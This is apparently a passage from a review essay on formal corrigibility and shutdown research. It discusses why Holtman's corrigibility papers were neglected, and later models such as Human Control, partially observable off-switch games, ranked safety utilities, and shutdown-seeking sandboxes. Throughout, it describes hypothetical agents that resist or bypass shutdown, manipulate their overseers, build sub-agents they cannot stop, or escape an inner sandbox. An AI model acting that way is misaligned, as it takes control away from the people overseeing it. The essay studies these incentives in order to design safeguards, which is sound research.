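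The argument that followed was largely about the abstract, where Holtman describes a safety layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", including future AGI. Turner read this as a claim about how real, deployed systems would behave, and thought that proving it in one paper would be an absolute breakthrough. Turner's own papers put POWER in capitals so that readers would not confuse the formal quantity with the everyday idea.

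Holtman, puzzled, replied that mathematical papers routinely give ordinary words formal meanings, and that his abstract said the layer worked "in a large set of non-hostile universes". Much of the 35-page paper explores that condition. He suspected that his critics were hoping for mathematics that would remove all risk in all circumstances, and were disappointed in advance. Turner answered that the comment was meant to explain why the abstract made Turner hesitate to read on, not to judge the paper's contributions.

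Turner seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. The abstract opens with a plain-language definition of a corrigible agent and a promise to show how to build one, and the restriction comes only later. Still, two people who had thought about this problem as hard as anyone had not read the one paper that reported largely solving the 2015 version, and one of them had not known it existed.

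The paper did have readers. Another participant in the same thread liked it and questioned its notation in some detail. Holtman was also known in the community, and Turner later thanked him, among many others, for comments on a post about the benefits of corrigibility.

### Reasons that readers gave

Yudkowsky and Turner gave their reasons for doubt on the record. Most other explanations for how much attention the work received came later, often from Holtman, who has an obvious stake in the answer.

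The meaning of "corrigibility" was part of the trouble, in 2021 and earlier. Under an earlier post, *Double corrigibility*, a commenter from MIRI objected that the post used the word for what MIRI called utility indifference. MIRI used "corrigibility" for the whole vague problem, and indifference was only one attempt at solving it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, then gave a 2017 post the same title as the 2015 paper but wrote mostly about agents that actively help people to correct them. In 2019 Holtman assumed that readers would take the word to mean the 2015 paper's list of requirements. He found out late that year that they did not, and afterwards avoided the word in his papers except when discussing related work.

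This explains why people who opened the paper might have felt misled, but it does less to explain why so few opened it. Holtman's later papers hardly use the word, and he says they were somewhat neglected too. Dropping the word may even have made them harder to find.

Another explanation, which Holtman suggested, is that readers wanted complete solutions and he could offer only conditional ones. As a former safety engineer, he was used to accepting that some risk remains. He also complained that critics can always invent an environment in which a given design fails, then conclude that the "real" problem is untouched. But this doesn't explain why people read the power-seeking theorems, which are at least as conditional. Readers may look harder for exceptions to Holtman's designs because a safeguard has to hold in the environment where someone will use it, while the theorems are warnings, which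 are interesting if they hold in some plausible environments.

The gap between the models and deep learning also put off at least one reader. After reading less than half of the 2019 paper, this reader called it a solution for a toy problem. The reader added that it would still be a big deal if it worked, but that the hard part of alignment was how a training procedure produces a particular model, which a well-designed utility function did not settle. Turner had similar doubts in 2021 about the messy models of real systems.

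The 2021 power-seeking theorems had the largest audience of any of this work, even though they assume finite environments and perfectly optimal policies, so distance from practice cannot explain attention in general. It probably mattered more for whether engineers used a result than for whether other theorists read it.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

Holtman later said that he could not fully blame people for neglecting the 2019 paper, because it was full of dense mathematics. He has advised people to read *Counterfactual Planning* first and perhaps never to read the 2019 paper. Readers also found the paper difficult. One asked for a technical summary because the paper was 35 pages long and no summary seemed to exist. Another spent an hour or two writing one, but Holtman disputed its conclusion. A third spent tens of minutes tracking down definitions to establish one simple fact about what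 the agent expects, and did not want to spend a day or two tidying up the rest.

He was more upset about the two follow-up papers, which present the same results with easier mathematics. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, they should have received more attention than the first paper. People may already have judged the whole project by the first paper when the follow-ups appeared, though nobody seems to have said so.

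Affiliation is easier to check, at least in part. Riedel and Deibel attributed 73 of the 92 technical papers from 2019, and 50 of the 82 from 2020, to 17 organisations with a focus on safety. They left the other 19 and 32 out of their main analysis. They could ask an organisation for a list of its papers, but could find outside work only by combing through reviews and other literature, which they thought would bias the results. Independent authors were therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their work. If one review missed a paper, the next compiler was less likely to find it.

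Holtman describes his safety research as self-funded. He later went to work almost full-time on AI policy, including the technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act, and no longer had time to follow the forum debates about his results. No students or colleagues took over explaining them. MIRI, the organisation that had posed the shutdown problem, was not much help either, because it had adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default and published little in these years.

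Obscurity does not explain well which work received attention. A graduate student wrote the most discussed theorems, while an overview omitted the causal incentives group even though DeepMind backed it. "The Off-Switch Game" is even harder to explain this way. The paper stated from the start that the robot's reason to defer would fade as it learned. Holtman thought that designers could fix this in various ways, such as by not letting the agent learn too much, and found it curious that he knew of very little follow-up work on such fixes, from the original authors or anyone else.

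His remark deserves somewhat less weight because his last comprehensive search of the literature was in 2019. Carey, Freedman and Gleave, and others examined how deference breaks down, although they mostly mapped the problem and tested partial fixes. Even so, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded was well placed to pursue it. At the end of 2021 it had around $11 million in cash and pledges, and its researchers published so much that the donors' review could cover only a sample. Most of the sampled work was about using people's behaviour or feedback to learn what they want, and some was about interpreting neural networks. The simplest explanation is that these researchers found other problems more promising, though none of them appears to have given that as the reason.

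Discussion was also split between papers and forums, so someone who followed only one would have missed much of the other. Holtman noted in 2021 that some questions about corrigibility had been argued over at length in posts and comments, but that he had not seen them discussed in a paper. One was whether Christiano's plan for training AI systems with the help of other AI systems would make them corrigible as a by-product. It could also be hard to tell that a paper was relevant. Holtman counts *Safely Interruptible Agents* as a solution to part of the 2015 problem, but Orseau and Armstrong never related their result to the 2015 requirements, and their title does not use the word "corrigibility".

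Authors could get round this by publishing in both places, as Turner did with a widely read post and a conference paper on the same theorems. Holtman also published in both, with a series of posts on counterfactual planning, but received much less attention. So the split probably reduced everyone's readership without determining whose work was widely read. Turner's subject may have mattered more. A theorem that seems to show that most goals lead to power-seeking bears on whether AI is dangerous at all, a question that also interested people outside the field. A payment that makes an agent indifferent to its shutdown button interests mainly people who already think AI is dangerous.

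Two wider explanations concern the direction of the field. The first is the belief, which Yudkowsky has stated most strongly, that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning itself, because an agent that plans towards outcomes will find reasons to resist correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* treats this difficulty as a source of MIRI's confidence that alignment is hard. Someone who holds this belief has little reason to study another proof about a utility maximiser. According to Holtman, many people held it at second hand. When he asked why they thought nobody could build a corrigible agent, they tended to answer "because MIRI", without having read MIRI's technical papers, which prove only that one approach fails. The second explanation is that researchers moved to language models and to training them on human feedback. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment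 and safety* (2023) found that the active lines of research had "changed completely" in five years, and the conference counts fit this account, with 457 papers on alignment training against 27 on agent foundations. But the number of safety papers rose sharply only in 2024, too late to explain why hardly anyone had read a paper from 2019 by early 2021. The shift is a better explanation of why so few people went back to it, and neither Yudkowsky nor Turner mentioned it as a reason for not having read the paper.

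## What later shutdown research took from this work, 2023 to 2026

Formal work on shutdown continued after most of the field had turned to language models. Philosophers and game theorists now contribute to it alongside machine-learning researchers. Some papers extend the earlier models directly, while others cite them only as evidence that the problem is hard.

### Human control in a causal diagram

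In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023), who had helped develop causal influence diagrams, applied them to the whole shutdown problem. They wanted a formal definition of corrigibility and a single framework for comparing existing designs. They use a structural causal influence model with two decisions, so the agent can first influence the human and later obey or disobey. A path leads from the first decision to the human's request H, then to the second decision, the shutdown event S and the human's utility U. H = 0 means that the human asks for shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and any sub-agents have stopped. Because the decision to obey is separate from the shutdown itself, the model can represent an agent that tries to obey but has built sub-agents it can no longer stop.

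Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose the conversation is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the other half, and shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. The chatbot can manipulate users into requesting the opposite of what they otherwise would have. It can then obey the request or do the reverse. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate users and obeys them shuts down for those who dislike the conversation and keeps talking to the rest, so it is worth 0.5 on average.

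Carey and Everitt define three properties:

- Obedience: the agent would certainly shut down if something made the human request it, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. This covers requests that the human would never actually make.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human can see, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human.

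Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would not dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Their main result is that the human's expected utility under such a policy is never negative. The proof considers two cases, depending on what the human sees. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, the human gets at least that value whether or not they request shutdown. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as with immediate shutdown, which caution guarantees is worth at least 0.

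A chatbot that manipulates every user and then does the opposite of what they ask is also worth 0.5, because the two reversals cancel out and it stops for exactly the right users. Carey and Everitt call such a policy "shutdown aligned" because it shuts down when it should, whether or not it follows instructions. But if the users' values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would be worth −1, while shutdown would be worth 0.

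Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents are non-obstructive, meaning that people would do no worse with the agent than without it, even if they had different goals and acted on them. Michael Dennis then suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt largely confirm the idea. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves vigilance intact exactly when the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance. If an agent disobeys even rarely, there is therefore some possible set of values under which the human would have been better off if it had shut down.

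The framework can also be used to compare older designs. In one test, the agent gets a small reward for manipulating its overseer, whatever the effect on the button. A utility-indifferent agent manipulates the overseer and then obeys every request it receives, but some overseers who should have requested shutdown no longer do. Each such failure is a loss of 4 for the human, and the average outcome is −0.25. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, does no better in this test. Under this design, the agent plans both for a request and for no request, but ignores its own influence on which occurs. It therefore has a reason to stay able to shut down and to avoid building sub-agents that it can't stop, but no reason to keep the human well informed.

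In another test, on assistance games, the human has one of three preferences, and the robot has two models of how manipulation would distort the human's report. The robot gets slightly more from manipulation if it decodes the report correctly, so it manipulates the human and decodes the report with the model it considers more likely. It gets a little over 2/3 if that model is right and −2/3 if it is wrong. If it didn't manipulate the human and did as it was told, it would get 2/3 under either model. Carey had made the same complaint about wrong priors in 2017, though here the error is about the human's behaviour, not the reward.

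Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. These three conditions define shutdown instructability, so the algorithm finds a shutdown instructable policy if one exists. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and present the conditions as a target for approximate methods, such as having AI systems debate the merits of a plan or penalising irreversible effects. Obedience does not depend on human values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, and cutting the power is a poor one for a system that runs an electricity network.

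The work on shutdown instructability makes full use of the earlier formalism, but for a different purpose. Researchers used the diagrams of 2019 to 2022 to determine what an optimal agent would have an incentive to control. Shutdown instructability describes only the agent's behaviour and its consequences, which people can test without knowing how the agent works. The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is used mainly to explain why indifferent agents do not try to influence the shutdown request.

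Later research makes less use of Holtman's work. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* cites the 2019 paper as one of several versions of utility indifference. However, the version it analyses uses the conditional probabilities of the 2015 formula, and it doesn't mention that Holtman had repaired the formula by replacing them. Its counterexample would probably defeat Holtman's agent too, because that agent pursues only its normal goal before the button is pressed and would take the small reward for manipulation.

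### A machine that knows something its human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), whose authors include Stuart Russell, drops that assumption but keeps most of the others, including that the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, the game lasts one round and both players want the same outcome. Even under these conditions, the best plan for the pair can require the machine to act without asking.

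In the paper's main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
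|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A human with version 1.0 faces an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. A human with version 2.0 faces an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The plan is therefore worth 1 overall.

Suppose the assistant runs code for version 1.0 at once and waits only when it has code for version 2.0. Running the older code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the assistant waits, the human agrees only with version 2.0, which gives an average of 2.5. The whole plan is worth (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75, more than any other plan. An assistant with exactly the human's goals therefore bypasses its off switch half the time.

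One might expect a better-informed human to get more deference. This holds at the extremes. If the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss, and if the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to. Between these extremes, the pattern can reverse. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the values are:

| | Code A | Code B |
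|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait, which is worth 1. If the human can see the full number, always waiting is worth 7/6, but running code A at once and waiting only with code B is worth 4/3. The full number lets the human identify the one disastrous case, version 1.0 with code B, provided the human can infer from being asked which code the assistant has.

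Waiting therefore works partly as a signal, but the same reversal can occur when the human infers nothing from being asked, so signaling doesn't fully explain it. Letting the assistant send messages does not reliably help. If it can report everything it sees, it can always defer without loss. But if its set of messages is limited, adding one more can turn an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

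The paper gives two reasons why this behaviour matters even if it gives the human the highest payoff. A payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, and it is useful in any case to know when an assistant would avoid shutdown. These reasons are reasonable, but the examples are much milder than Carey's because nobody has ordered the assistant to stop and both players know the plan it is following.

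The paper builds directly on the off-switch game and credits Wängberg, Carey, and Freedman and Gleave with relaxing other assumptions. It does not address the game's oldest problem, that the machine defers less as it learns. Its game lasts only one round, which gives the machine no time to learn, and the paper leaves longer games to future work.

### Learning preferences from messages

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also rebuild the original game, but focus on the source of the robot's uncertainty. They find it counterintuitive that an earlier Bayesian version defines an irrational human as one who minimises utility, the definition Wängberg and colleagues had used. They also criticise that version because its robot does not learn the human's preferences.

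In their game, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, for example that a risotto with 6.5 units of butter is better than one with 3.5. The human sometimes misranks recipes of similar quality. The robot fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the comparisons to get a range of plausible utility functions and a probability for each. It then considers a new recipe and decides whether to use it, keep the old one or ask the human.

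The conclusions about when the robot should defer match those of 2016. The paper adds that if sending a message reduces the payoff, a robot that is certain of the human's utility will not ask even a rational human. The results change little when the human cannot rank two options or has several conflicting aims.

The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept some measure of uncertainty deferred in some cases, and it made little difference which of three approximations they used. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that do not represent uncertainty.

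This is good advice if the off-switch game describes the system. But Benavoli and colleagues count any choice other than asking as disabling the off switch, even though a robot that decides to keep the old recipe has not resisted anyone. Their robot's uncertainty also comes from limited data, so more comparisons should reduce both its uncertainty and its reason to defer. They leave repeated games to future work, along with the question of whether designers could choose a prior that favours deference.

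### Five ranked utilities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi rewards deference directly instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty to produce it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with the weights far enough apart that the higher-ranked safety goals take priority over the task whenever they conflict.

| Rank | Utility | How the agent scores |
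|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | A penalty for any expected change in whether the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | A penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be met |
| 5 | The task | The ordinary payoff, between −B and B |

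The setting is the partially observable game, except that the agent can also speak. The fourth utility adapts attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting side effects that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020. Nayebi's first theorem is that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for the human, preserves the switch, tells the truth, keeps its impact as low as possible and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can. Much of this follows from the definitions, since the agent gets its most heavily weighted reward for waiting. The proof adds conditions on the weights under which no task payoff can outweigh the safety terms.

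In the file-deletion example, an agent rewarded for waiting always waits. If it cannot communicate with the human, this reduces the payoff from 1.75 to 1. But if it can truthfully tell the human which code it has, the human approves exactly the two good combinations, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Nayebi also borrows a result from Carey and Everitt, which implies that the human's expected utility is not negative if the system is corrigible and the extra assumptions of vigilance and caution hold. Corrigibility alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because a human may approve harmful actions.

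A further theorem covers several rounds and agents that create copies of themselves, which inherit the same utilities. It allows for errors in learning the utilities and in planning, and bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The conditions of the theorem are much more restrictive than this description suggests. Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights and γ for the discount factor. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed

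2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, and because the weights fall with rank, the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives an outcome two steps away at most about 1.2% of the weight of an immediate one. Larger weights on the higher-ranked utilities don't help, because they increase the sum in brackets.

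The theorem's guarantee of net benefit over several rounds is even narrower. As stated, it applies only if the expected task payoff is at least B in every safe situation. Because B is also the largest possible payoff, the expected payoff must be exactly B, and at that value the formula allows no error. The single-round theorem is therefore sound, but its conclusion is close to its assumptions. The multi-round version establishes very little about agents that plan ahead.

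Nayebi is more cautious about attackers, who could overwrite the five utilities. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, since it would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Nayebi argues that a check is feasible over a fixed number of steps, and sees the main remaining work as ordinary machine learning, such as extending measures of truthfulness from short chats to agents that work for hours.

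### Preferences in place of rewards

Philosophers studied shutdown with different tools. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) takes the problem from Soares and colleagues. Its model resembles a Markov decision process but has no reward function. It describes an already trained agent by its beliefs and its preferences between possible histories. The model therefore does not assume that the reward function is the agent's goal, an assumption in the power-seeking theorems that Turner came to regret.

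At some point, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Say that these choices make the probability of a press 30%, 10% and 60%. Thornley proves three theorems, which run roughly as follows:

- An agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.
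- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Soares and colleagues had proved similar results for agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's theorems have weaker conditions, so they cover more kinds of agent. They also predict actions as well as incentives. Thornley lists the off-switch game, safe interruptibility, the power-seeking theorems and *Human Control* among earlier work, but the proofs do not rely on them.

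The theorems also serve as a guide, because a safe agent must violate at least one of their conditions. Thornley's later proposal focuses on the agent's preferences. An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one option makes it prefer that option, or it may have a "preferential gap", in which case a small improvement may make no difference. Utility indifference depends on an exact balance, and in Holtman's simulation a tiny gain in output upset that balance. An agent with a preferential gap could ignore such a gain.

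Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried to train such agents. The aim is an agent with preferences only between histories of the same length, so that it has no preference for a longer life over a shorter one. They used gridworlds of the kind that Leike and colleagues had introduced, in which the agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. Their measure of neutrality is

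−Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that a run lasts l steps. It is highest when all possible lengths are equally likely. Their measure of usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this form of safety greatly reduces what an agent achieves. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows ten. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every coin it can scores perfectly on usefulness, but averages only 5.5 coins. An ordinary agent would delay shutdown and collect ten. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "useful".

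The comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, because an agent can get the missing coins only by delaying its shutdown. The loss is more worrying when nobody wants the agent to stop, for instance if it could finish an urgent job by recharging its battery. Neutrality alone also does not prevent interference, since the neutral agent in the example still delays its shutdown in half of its runs.

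### What difference a request makes

Thorstad's larger argument is about how researchers pose the problem. He wants to know whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, so he considers only shutdown requests made in that situation. He also drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, since causing it might be desirable if the agent's actions were leading to disaster.

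Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than not, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once asked, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. The agent may also care about respecting people's wishes, which would violate Thornley's assumption that it is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the shutdown button.

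The point about evidence comes from the off-switch game, which Thorstad calls a standard solution. But Carey's robot with the sign error did not stop when asked to shut down. Thorstad refers readers to Neth for objections, but cites neither Carey's games nor the work of Milli and colleagues on missing features. He says that defenders of Thornley's argument could assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, but asks them to support that assumption. Carey's games show that a small mistake can cause such confusion, even in an agent built to serve its human, but they do not show that it is likely.

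Thorstad also examines a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, the clearest descendant of the power-seeking theorems. They assume that an agent learns a reward function that produces the right behaviour in its training situations, and that every such function is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation, in which one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to states it has never seen. If a learned reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well, and so is equally likely. Under this second function, shutdown is not optimal if the agent cares enough about the future. If there are nine such states, the chance that the agent shuts down falls to about one in ten.

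The swap comes directly from Turner and colleagues. The assumption of equal likelihood is new, and it turns a count of reward functions into a probability. Thorstad finds it implausible because trained systems generalise. A person who has learned not to steal does not need separate training not to steal an unattended albino snake, and a model that has learned about theft is unlikely to treat the case as wholly new. This criticism of the probabilities seems right, but it leaves open how an agent would generalise to a shutdown request if its training included few of them. Thorstad accepts that more such training might improve safety.

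### Agents that want to be switched off

All these designs try to stop an agent from wanting to avoid shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and helpfulness its second. The agent pursues the second goal only because it cannot reach the shutdown button. If it becomes more capable than its designers expected, it reaches the button and switches itself off.

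Conitzer imagines a deliberately weak sandbox inside one that is as strong as possible. Any dangerous ability would give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox, and just outside it is a simple shutdown button. For example, if designers worry about unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person.

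This deliberately breaks the 2015 requirement that the agent have no incentive to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Like Soares and colleagues, Conitzer worries that such an agent might do harm. It might blow up the world to ensure its own shutdown, or first build other AIs to check that it has really stopped. The proposed remedy is to make the harmless route to shutdown much quicker than any other.

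Conitzer also gives an informal theorem, which says that people will never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Before building the dangerous system, people test one that falls between the two.
- That system escapes at once and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

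The conclusion follows immediately, and Conitzer offers the theorem mainly to show how much one would have to assume. Designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and people would have to resist making the inner sandbox a little stronger each time an AI switched itself off. The idea is attractive partly because it does not need a vigilant human to notice the danger, but the last assumption means it still relies on human judgement in a similar way, since people have to respond properly to the shutdown. An AI that people had come to rely on might also reach the button years later, at a bad moment.

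The idea has a precedent in *Death and suicide in universal artificial intelligence* (2016), in which Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter studied what AIXI, an idealised agent, would do if it could die. They treated death as equivalent to a reward of 0 forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent has no reason to seek death. Subtracting 1 from every ordinary reward puts them between −1 and 0, which makes death the best possible outcome. The same subtraction would not change the behaviour of an agent that could not die.

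In the 2016 paper, an apparently harmless choice of scale determines whether an agent seeks or avoids its own termination. Conitzer wants to design the agent to seek termination, and adds a second goal and an obstacle so that it does some work in the meantime. Conitzer names the 2016 paper as closely related, along with *Shutdown-seeking AI* by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, which is closer still. But Conitzer does not use the mathematics of AIXI, and cites the off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems only as background.

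### Which tools are still in use

The reference lists of five of these papers show how unevenly the earlier work has travelled.

| Later paper | Off-switch game | Causal influence diagrams before 2023 | Safe interruptibility | Holtman's designs | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and Everitt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
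| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thorstad | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conitzer | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Later researchers have used the off-switch game more than any other tool from this work. It is simple enough that they can change one assumption at a time, as three of the papers discussed here do. Krakovna and Kramár also use the swapping argument from the power-seeking theorems, and Tarsney uses a more general form of it. The 2017 gridworlds are still used as a test that is easy to run, and the model of overridden actions has a practical use in drones.

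*Human Control* is the only paper that fully applies causal influence diagrams to shutdown. Nayebi uses a theorem from it but restates the theorem's conditions for the off-switch game, without a diagram. None of the later designs discussed here starts by drawing a graph and checking it for response or control incentives, which was the method's original purpose.

The later papers covered here mostly just cite safe interruptibility. Nayebi and Thorstad mention it as earlier work on shutdown, but neither uses its definition or convergence proofs. None of these papers develops Holtman's balancing payment or counterfactual planning, though Carey and Everitt could naturally have examined them in their tests of indifference. Nor does any develop the check for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed, or construct the small, rigorously verified shutdown module that Carey asked for in 2017.
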